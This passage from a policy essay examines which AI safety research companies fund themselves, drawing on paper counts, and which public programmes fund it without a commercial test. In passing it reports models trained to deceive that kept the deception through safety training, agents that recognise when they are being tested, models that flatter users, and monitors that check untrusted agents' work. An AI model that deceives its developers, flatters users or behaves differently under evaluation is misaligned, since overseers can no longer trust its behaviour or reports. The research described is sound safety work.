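The Pentagon is still working on its own demand. In May 2026 Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, described four barriers to the military's use of formal methods:

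- Too few people in government and industry have the necessary skills.
- Many people wrongly believe that the cost and delay are always prohibitive.
- No clear policy recognises or rewards the use of these methods.
- Specialists and their tools are hard to fit into ordinary software development.

Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, also reported more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's formal methods into military acquisition programmes. A 2025 Pentagon assessment found benefits for cost, quality and schedule in one such purchase. But Shull was still asking industry to help explain both the value of formal methods to the military and how the government should write the requirements and judge whether the work had succeeded. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for a strategy to bring DARPA's research into production. The contract requirements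 that HACMS's managers had hoped for in 2017 had evidently not become routine.

One proposal has five levels, so that programmes could start with cheaper methods. At the lowest level, a contractor would provide an automatically generated description of how the parts of its software fit together. A higher level would require evidence of memory safety, and the highest would require proofs that the software does what it should and resists specified attacks. DARPA is also running pilot projects until 2028 to measure costs and benefits, and in 2025 it funded companies to show that advanced formal methods are commercially viable. DARPA had developed the field without a commercial test, but the field now faces one as its methods move into wider use.

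AI could greatly change these costs. In 2025 the National Academies considered AI tools for writing proofs promising, but thought much of the work still depended on human ingenuity. AI has since become far better at writing computer-checked proofs, so labour estimates from that time are a poor guide to what a new project would need. Shull's 2026 presentation still lists a shortage of experts and gives no figure for savings from AI. Someone also has to state correctly what the software should do, because even a perfect proof doesn't protect users if the specification is wrong.

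If AI cut the 11 person-years of proof for seL4 by 90%, the remaining 1.1 person-years would equal 55% of the labour spent designing and writing the kernel. That is close to the 58% that formal work added to LOCK's security-critical software. Few customers bought highly secure systems at that sort of premium around 1990, although slow evaluation and export controls also discouraged them.

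## Which safety research AI companies pay for themselves

Amazon paid for proofs about its own software because they helped its engineers work faster. AI companies likewise pay for some safety research without a public grant. A commercial-viability test does little harm to this research, because companies fund it whatever the government decides. The test matters much more for research that companies neglect, which has to rely on public money or donations.

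The papers that companies publish are the main evidence of what they fund, though a company can also study a problem and tell nobody.

### Eighty papers from three companies

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches. They added two approaches that only outside researchers seemed to be publishing on.

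They also considered three reasons a company might pay for each kind of research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. They described these incentives without scoring them, so "strong", "mixed" and "weak" in the table summarise their descriptions.

| Approach | Papers | Companies' incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Strong: makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
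| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Mixed: attracts technical staff and may improve models, but could hasten regulation |
| Robustness | 10 | Strong: lets companies sell AI for riskier uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak for now: the remedies could make AI less capable |
| Honest AI | 3 | Strong if the methods work: could open new markets |
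| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: a long-term bet that doesn't help current products |
| Unlearning | 2 | Mixed: helps with privacy law but adds little to usefulness |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Weak: risks bad publicity, regulation and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed: useful for AI agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Weak: little publicity value and no relevant regulation |

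Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon, from a trained model. A model organism is a simple AI model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem, much as biologists study mice. Control aims to prevent harm even from a model inclined to act against its developer's wishes, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check the code it writes.

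The four largest approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. The deception study would probably count as work on model organisms, which accounts for only one. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company with clear evidence that its products might be unsafe is more likely to lose a negligence case if something goes wrong. The study could therefore have negative value to the company, in which case the company wouldn't do it even if a grant covered the whole cost.

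Yet Anthropic paid for and published such a study. Its researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that the deception generally survived standard safety training. The values of founders and employees, which Delaney and colleagues left out of their analysis, may explain why a company sometimes acts against its apparent interests. Delaney and colleagues make a similar suggestion about interpretability, where Anthropic wrote most of the papers.

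Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money. They thought companies would do more on honesty, power-seeking, unlearning and control. One reader asked why control wasn't on the list of neglected work, since it had no papers and companies had weak incentives to work on it. The report suggests the reason is that companies would probably take it up if outsiders showed that it worked.

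The counts are uncertain. The web page *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, published by the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the first version's total of 61 papers, which was too low because of a fault in the code. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability work. Delaney replied that the missing papers' titles lacked the keywords and that the company's website didn't link to the papers.

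Conmy listed five papers and two blog posts that the search had missed. Adding all seven would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% of the total, and the same approaches would still look neglected. But the search may have missed work in other areas too. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, fell outside the search rules, so the zero for multi-agent safety doesn't mean that companies did no work in that area.

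### Do business incentives explain the gaps?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compares 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. About 12% of the papers (1,178) concerned safety or reliability. After Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers, the share was 16% at the companies and 12% at the universities.

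The companies devoted a larger share of their published research to safety than the universities did, but Strauss and colleagues worry about the companies' choice of topics. Company papers increasingly dealt with training and testing models before release, and only 4% covered high-risk uses and effects such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since evidence of harm could reduce sales or help someone sue. They also blame researchers' preoccupation with existential risk.

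Universities don't sell chatbots, so their papers help test the commercial explanation. About 6% of university papers covered the same high-risk topics. At that rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67. The table converts the counts for each topic into rates.

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
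| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Effects on behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The companies wrote about accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, at twice the universities' rate. The commercial explanation fits this difference well, since customers notice these errors, and it also fits the low figure for misinformation. The difference in medicine may have another cause, since several of the universities have medical schools. Papers on flattery, persuasion and similar effects were about equally rare in both groups, although a company might seem to have the most to hide on these topics.

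Excluding accuracy, the high-risk topics made up about 3% of company papers and 5% of university papers. Business incentives probably explain some of that difference, but they can't easily explain why the universities' figure is so low. The measure is also rough, because Strauss and colleagues searched for keywords in all the generative AI papers, and only 18% of those that matched the finance keywords were about safety.

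University researchers may write little about deployed systems because they can't observe them. Companies hold the records of conversations and incidents, and could be sued for sharing them. If this is the reason, commercial incentives also limit research at universities that have no product to protect.

Safety research outside these eleven institutions also neglects deployed systems. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats harm to Black communities, examined papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 safety papers, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Among AI ethics papers, both figures were nearly 5%. Silva defined safety narrowly and classified most research on bias as ethics, so part of the difference comes from the definitions.

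Chatbot addiction should be the clearest case of a problem companies have a commercial reason not to study, because a company that encourages people to log off loses business. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found only 10 papers on threats to users' thinking and mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. They list five likely causes: corporate incentives, regulation that directs attention to other harms, the difficulty of detecting these harms, researchers' preference for problems that yield quick results, and industry's influence over universities. They say they rely heavily on their own perception for this list. If the problem is hard to measure and slow to study, dropping a commercial test from public grants might not attract many more researchers to it.

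### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists company papers that could help prevent extreme harm from AI. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The list runs to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
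| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Three companies wrote 114 of the 127 papers. The institute found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. A government that left this research to industry would therefore depend on very few firms, whose output can change quickly. Anthropic's output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell by almost a third.

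These totals don't show which approaches the companies chose, and the best recent figures by topic cover the whole field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) identifies 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Of these, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 45 were on multi-agent safety, 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms. About nine-tenths of the 2,328 papers had no identified author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the shortage of papers on the last four topics isn't confined to companies.

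Silva counted even fewer: 19 papers on multi-agent safety, 14 on scheming and deception, 3 on model organisms and 2 on control. The two counts cover some of the same conferences but different years, and in both, an AI model sorted papers by title and abstract. These topics are rare in both counts, but the numbers differ.

Conference papers are a poor guide to research on control and model organisms, however, because much safety research appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts. Anthropic publishes many results on a separate alignment website, including an open-source copy of a model organism. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also pays outside researchers to work for four months on topics that include control and model organisms. Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI mentor researchers in the same areas.

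Delaney and colleagues were therefore right to expect more company interest in control, but probably too pessimistic about model organisms, at least at Anthropic. There is no comparable sign of a change for multi-agent safety, which accounts for 45 of the conference papers, only 2% of the total.

### Safety research that became useful to companies

Training from human feedback is the clearest example of safety research that became part of a successful product. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers at OpenAI, then a non-profit, and at DeepMind, which Google already owned, published an influential version in 2017, so OpenAI's donors and Google were the first to pay for it. The early experiments used simulated robots and video games, and an applicant for an SBIR award would have struggled to name a customer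 for that work.

Delaney and colleagues note that the method began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots much more helpful. OpenAI's 2022 paper on using it to make language models follow instructions has been cited about 13,000 times. Companies have since become more secretive about training. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that developers of the most capable systems disclose the least and increasingly withhold their training code.

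Commercial success also affected which versions of the idea received attention. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour improvements that work now over slower ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Training on people's preferences can also make a model flatter its users, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters them to a correct one. A company might be slow to fix this if users enjoy it.

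AI companies have funded interpretability research for years, although it has no comparable product. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as deception and unsafe code, then changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. The company paid for this work itself and published the results. Interpretability research is relatively easy to publish because it reveals little that an attacker could use. Its commercial value is indirect, since understanding models better may help a company improve them, and some governments may require AI decisions to be explainable.

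Support of this kind can end or change direction quickly. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in an older model did. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic to continue related work. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to methods that help with specific problems, so the more ambitious research lost a major backer. The team cited rapid progress in AI and the field's mixed record, and did not mention sales.

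Filters against misuse are much closer to an ordinary product. A business that builds its own service on a company's AI model may not get all the protections in that company's chatbot, so it has a reason to add a filter. This resembles Tsoy's model, in which firms that use an AI model pay for extra safety. Several software companies sell such filters, and Anthropic has developed its own.

But Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering among the thousands they examined, and little or no published research on how widely or how well businesses use these protections. The safety product that is easiest to sell was therefore among the least studied in public. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, since describing a defence in detail can help people get around it. The later count of conference papers includes 199 on safeguards, so open research may also have grown.

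Control may have come into use faster than any other approach. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly framed its work as control, and it came from outside the three companies. By 2026, OpenAI was running a system that reviews the work of its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may break company rules or go against the user's intentions. OpenAI has an interest in this because an agent that damages its software costs the company money. Such a system wouldn't appear in a count of papers unless somebody wrote one about it.

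### Research that stayed outside the market

AI companies have published very little on agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory. Researchers in this field look for exact mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency and optimisation, hoping that developers could then design AI more reliably. The work does nothing for current chatbots. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, was for years one of its leading supporters.

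The institute has moved away from the subject, saying it had grown pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in time. This doesn't show that a lack of customers ended the research, since funders that don't require commercial viability can also lose confidence in a project. But when few or no companies are interested in a field, one non-profit's change of mind can remove much of the field's support.

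### Can government testing create customers?

Model evaluations are useful to both AI companies and governments. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of some general-purpose models, and Britain's AI Security Institute develops tests and runs them on models from leading companies. So companies have a reason to pay for evaluations that regulators will accept.

AI companies also have a reason to prefer easy safety tests. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design tests that look rigorous but that their models can pass easily. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this, because evaluators who are too strict may not be hired again, as in financial auditing. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and donors support evaluation research even if companies spend a lot on it. Evaluators also need a company's permission to examine a model closely.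 Anthropic limits deeper access to "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships".

Good safety evidence is worth much more to a company when the government can stop a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. If a model earned $5 million a day and a trusted test shortened such a suspension by ten days, the test would be worth up to $50 million to the company, far more than most safety studies cost.

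This demand would mostly be for tests of dangers that officials have already named. Company safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva argues that these frameworks determine which evaluations researchers build, and that the evaluations then influence which research gets funded and published. Government testing may not create a market. Britain's institute builds many of its own tests, so a small company selling a similar one might be competing with its best potential customer.

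Companies might pay for part of the deception study if a regulator asked for proof that a model doesn't deceive its operators. They would then need a reliable detector, and someone would have to check it on models known to be deceptive, which is one purpose of model organisms.

### Unpublished work, quality and money

Some of the most valuable safety research may never appear in these counts. Delaney and colleagues note that companies might keep work on honesty unpublished because it also improves their products. Robustness work may also be missing because publishing it can help attackers.

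Secrecy about other research creates the opposite error, making safety's share of a company's work look too large. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke estimated the share of each company's publications that concerned safety and found it falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers objected that the search had missed Anthropic's alignment website, and that companies rarely publish research on making their best models more capable. If a company has 10 safety projects and 90 others, and publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 40% of its publications but 10% of its projects.

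The counts also don't measure quality. Stein-Perlman, who compiled the *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, planned to have safety researchers score each paper but gave up, largely because he expected to struggle to find enough of them. He also wanted to give smaller companies more credit for the same output but found their size too hard to measure. Ryan Greenblatt, lead author of the 2024 control paper, thinks research outside the companies has probably contributed more to safety in total. Paper counts can't confirm or refute his judgment.

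Spending would be a better measure of what companies support than a paper count, which gives a week's analysis the same weight as a two-year experiment. The Future of Life Institute reports some of the money that companies give to outside researchers. Google DeepMind's fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a British government fund for alignment research in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer researchers free use of their models, usually worth about $1,000 or less. The institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI or Mistral.

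Academics, non-profits and independent researchers can apply to Google DeepMind's fund, so the team behind the deception study would be eligible without founding a company. The fund's priorities include the alignment of advanced models, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. Multi-agent safety is not among the priorities that the institute lists.

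## Public funding for AI safety without a commercial test

Public money with no commercial test could also fund the deception study. American and British agencies have offered such money specifically for AI safety since 2023. The programmes are small and their plans have changed often, but mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the research had a buyer.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023 with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car. NSF planned about 18 awards for a total of $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024 (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). The largest awards, which had no commercial test, could reach $1.5 million over four years, about as much as an SBIR firm can get from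 NSF for Phases I and II together.

The eligibility rules were almost the reverse of SBIR's. Only universities and non-profit organisations could apply, and NSF prohibited them from offering to share project costs, so a rich university could not improve its chances by contributing its own money. NSF also excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving standard measures such as accuracy. AI companies already have good reason to pay for accuracy, so this rule directed public money towards work they were more likely to neglect.

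The deception study would have suited the programme's aims fairly well. NSF wanted to prevent failures such as systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it welcomed methods for reading a model's internal logic. But applicants had to define safety precisely and explain how they would establish whether a system met that definition. A team still trying to find out how deception arises might struggle to do this. Reviewers could have rejected the study as too exploratory without considering its commercial prospects.

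NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The total is close to the amount planned for a single year, so it probably covers only the first of the programme's two competitions. The second had a deadline in January 2024.

Most of the 11 projects concern machines that act in the physical world. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to test driving software in rare but realistic situations until it failed, then improve it to prevent the same failure. Another team worked on power systems. Two projects clearly concern generative AI, including one at Harvard on mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour.

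Removing a commercial test doesn't reserve the money for research without a buyer, because reviewers may still prefer work with an obvious use. A carmaker might well have paid for the Virginia project, for example. The programme also funded the Harvard theory, which would have been harder to sell.

NSF has since archived the programme's web page without giving a reason. The programme appears to have ended as planned. In its original call for proposals, NSF said the programme would run only in fiscal 2023 and 2024 and limited each researcher to two awards over that period. Still, NSF chose not to extend it, and researchers had to wait until 2026 for AI Forge, which covers some of the same topics.

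### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office for AI testing and standards. The programme funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness against attack.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme by arguing, much as Arrow did in 1962, that private industry underfunds some problems that matter to national security because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". NSF gives the same reason. Neither agency supports the claim with figures, and both were promoting a new programme. They blame the market and say nothing about commercial tests in other public programmes. But their statements show that officials sometimes treat the lack of a buyer as a reason to fund research.

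DARPA's report lists 15 research challenges, which draw on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Several are closer to the deception study than DARPA's earlier AI programmes were. One is how to trace an AI agent's strange behaviour back to a particular part of its training. Another is how to contain an agent that may be untrustworthy. A third is that capable agents can tell when they are being tested, which makes their results a poor guide to what they will do in use.

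Only US universities, including military academies, can apply to DARPA's AI Forge programme. *AI Forge Program* (DARPA, 2026) describes awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year. DARPA expects teams to share their results with the other participants, preferably under an open-source licence. GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the limit in the first round was $1.5 million before computing costs. Each university could submit only one proposal, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and control had to choose between them.

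DARPA is still interested in eventual buyers. When it asked universities about their abilities, it requested evidence of earlier technology transitions, such as licences and SBIR collaborations. It used this request to plan the programme and list interested universities, so a poor record did not exclude anyone. DARPA also hopes the research will reduce the risk enough for AI companies to invest in these subjects themselves. The rules on cost-sharing are less clear, because the website only refers applicants to the award criteria in the official notice.

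The one-year limit may be a bigger obstacle for the deception study than any of this. In that time, a team could train a few models and look for early signs of deception, but it would need another award to test whether those signs predicted anything. Alignment theorists would have even more trouble promising a result within 12 months.

In late August, the website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first round as closed to applicants. For the second round, the organisers replaced the 15 challenges with nine and added a fourth subject, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results that go beyond human expertise (GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*). They plan a new round about every six months.

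It is too early to judge AI Forge's results. Its yearly cost is also uncertain, because DARPA promises only "several" awards a year in its notice. Five awards at the first-round limit would cost $7.5 million plus computing.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to find ways of making advanced AI act as people intend. Universities, non-profits and companies from any country could apply. The deception study would fit this project better than either American programme, because one of the project's priority questions is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions.

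Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers assess whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. The "actionable" criterion comes closest to a commercial test, since applicants should explain how others will learn of and use their findings, and reviewers consider the needs of industry and regulators. But a developer that changed its training method after reading a published paper would count as a user even if it paid nothing.

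The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applicants. The Department of Defense funded 16% of its open-topic SBIR proposals, but the comparison is rough because the Alignment Project welcomed newcomers to the subject and its first application was short, which probably attracted many weak ideas.

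Some of the winning projects have no obvious customer. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what happens if designers make a system forget things. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make training outcomes easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The researchers train the checker to pursue as few aims of its own as possible, partly to reduce the risk of deception.

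These grants combine public and private money. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders also contributed. Canada's AI Safety Institute offered up to $1 million for Canadian research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

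The Alignment Project shows that some companies will help pay for safety research when a government organises the fund, even though it is tempting to let competitors pay. Each funder may score proposals by its own criteria, which could create a conflict of interest if a team wanted to show that a funder's model deceives its users.

In February 2026 the government promised a second round of Alignment Project funding for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. A team that missed the September 2025 deadline has therefore waited more than a year and doesn't know when it can next apply.

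The institute has also run a smaller Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits. Applicants had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*). The maker of the chatbot filter would find this condition hard to meet.

### Safeguarded AI and the cancelled £18 million grant

Safeguarded AI is the largest of these programmes. It has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work, such as running a power grid, while mathematical proofs limited the risk of harm.

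ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning needed for *Safeguarded AI*. Its call first offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the main competition shortly before the application deadline of 1 October 2025.

David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon appear without it. He had already concluded that he would probably not select anyone.

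ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme but moved it to open-source tools that help AI agents write mathematical proofs about software and other systems, according to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. For the teams that had prepared proposals, the result was the same as a budget cut. The stated reason for withdrawing the money from a non-profit safety laboratory was that the public no longer needed to pay for the work, although the withdrawal alone could suggest commercial pressure.

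ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call on physical systems such as power grids and moved its main effort to cybersecurity (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). Its current call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each "blue team" (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*). Companies and universities can apply, but ARIA usually expects more than half of the work to take place in Britain (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*).

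ARIA expects the programme's tools to be open source by default, but applications may include parts that a company can keep and sell. Applications should also address problems where widespread use could bring social or economic benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. This favours work whose benefits can be estimated, regardless of who receives them. A free application that prevented power cuts could qualify as easily as one that a company sold.

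This money would do little for the deception study, because the programme mainly checks the outputs of AI systems and does not study how those systems acquire their aims. The programme is much closer to the work of the verified-software researchers who lost their Australian funder in 2021. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously managed HACMS.

A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate and work together securely. One of its calls offers £100,000 to £3 million per team for open-source tools and fundamental research (Innovate UK Business Connect). Here, at least, a public agency is spending a substantial sum on multi-agent safety, a subject that AI companies have mostly left alone.

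### How much money there is

The table compares the four main programmes. Each yearly figure is the programme's total budget divided by its length in years, so it doesn't show what an agency spent in any particular year.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | NSF, with philanthropists | DARPA and NSF | UK government, with companies, philanthropists and other governments | ARIA |
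| Budget and period | $20 million planned, fiscal 2023–24 | No total given; first applications in 2026 | £27 million, first round launched in 2025 | £59 million, mid-2024 to end of 2027 |
| Yearly average | $10 million | Unknown | Unclear, since only one round has taken place | About £17 million |
| Who can apply | US universities and non-profits | US universities and military academies | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide | Companies and universities, working mostly in the UK |
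| Sharing of results | Applicants must submit a data plan | Open-source licence expected | Applicants explain how they will spread findings | Tools open by default; applications may be proprietary |
| Commercial test | None; cost-sharing prohibited | No sales forecast; cost-sharing rule unclear | None | None for tools; applications need large social or economic benefits |
| Position in 2026 | Archived | First round closed, second in preparation | Closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 | Now focused on cybersecurity |

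The table leaves out the European Union, several national programmes, and general research grants for which safety teams could compete with other computer scientists. Total public funding without a commercial test is therefore larger, perhaps much larger.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could have funded two of the 105 research areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, at the $10 million per area they assumed. Safeguarded AI has far more money but spends it on a single approach to safety.

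Philanthropy pays for some of the same work. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If the programme's planned $20 million budget included that grant, private donors supplied a quarter of it. But the grant may have increased research funding by less than $5 million, because NSF might have spent more of its own money without it.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also makes grants directly. One of its calls funds work that builds capacity in the field of AI risk, such as training new researchers. Grants range from small awards for individuals to several years of funding for an organisation. Applicants can apply at any time, and most hear back within three months (UCSC's *Open call*). That is more convenient than waiting for the Alignment Project to reopen, but the deception study would need a different call because this one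 is for capacity building.

Donors don't have to consider customers or defence needs, so they are well suited to funding non-commercial research. But they can also change their minds, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did about agent foundations. A public programme with a fixed budget and a published end date is a little more predictable, though it can also change at short notice, as ARIA's applicants found.

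### Computing power, access and staff

Some safety research needs more computing power as well as more money. To study how deception arises, a team has to train models repeatedly and examine them at each stage, which takes far more computing power than most universities have. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits, equal to a third of its initial £15 million budget. AI Forge doesn't count computing toward the $1.5 million limit and sets no fixed ceiling on it, so a team doesn't have to choose between hiring a researcher and running an experiment.

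Credits may let a team put thousands of questions to a company's best model, but not read the model's internal signals or see how the company trained it. A larger grant won't help if the company refuses to provide that access. The team could study a smaller model whose code and weights are public, but its findings might not hold for the most capable models. DARPA hopes that AI companies will take part in AI Forge and has promised access to their leading models, though it hasn't specified how deep that access will go.

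A shortage of experienced people is harder to measure. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, and AI Forge received nearly 130 responses from universities, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. These numbers suggest that many researchers want to do this work, but fewer may know how. The Alignment Project gave each shortlisted team four weeks with an expert to improve its proposal, which would probably have been unnecessary if most applicants already knew the field well.

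Some rules make staffing harder. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead an AI Forge project, although other foreign researchers can work on one if DARPA approves. A doctoral student needs several years of support, so a one-year award does little to train new people unless another follows it.

Small organisations can run short of cash even after they win a grant. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, so a non-profit that spends £50,000 a month has to cover at least the first £50,000 itself. A university can easily do this, but a new research group may not be able to.

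### What small budgets can show

A small budget for safety research is weak evidence that commercial tests have reduced its funding. A government might cut all science funding, or it might consider AI safety less urgent than cancer or defence. In either case, the deception study could lose its funding even if no public programme had a commercial test.

None of the agencies behind these four programmes has given poor commercial prospects as a reason for ending or cancelling anything. Only AI Forge's funders made such prospects central to their reasoning, and they created the programme because the prospects were poor.

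Abolishing SBIR and STTR would have raised these budgets by only about 3.8%. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would have received another $760,000 over two years, less than the cost of an average project.

Commercial considerations could still affect how much money a safety programme gets. At the launch of the Alignment Project, the UK government argued that solving alignment would encourage people to adopt AI and help keep Britain competitive. Ministers who think this way may pay more for research that reassures customers than for research that might alarm them, even though the application form contains nothing about sales.

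A breakdown of a government's whole AI research budget over several years would be more informative than the size of any one programme. If funding for safety and for other AI research both fell by 10%, the likely cause would be a general cut. If safety funding fell by 40% while other AI research grew, the government had probably changed its priorities. Testing whether a commercial preference caused the change would require separating the safety projects that had customers from those that did not. A government that had lost interest in safety would cut both kinds, whereas one that had become more commercial would keep funding chatbot filters and robustness tools and cut studies of deception.
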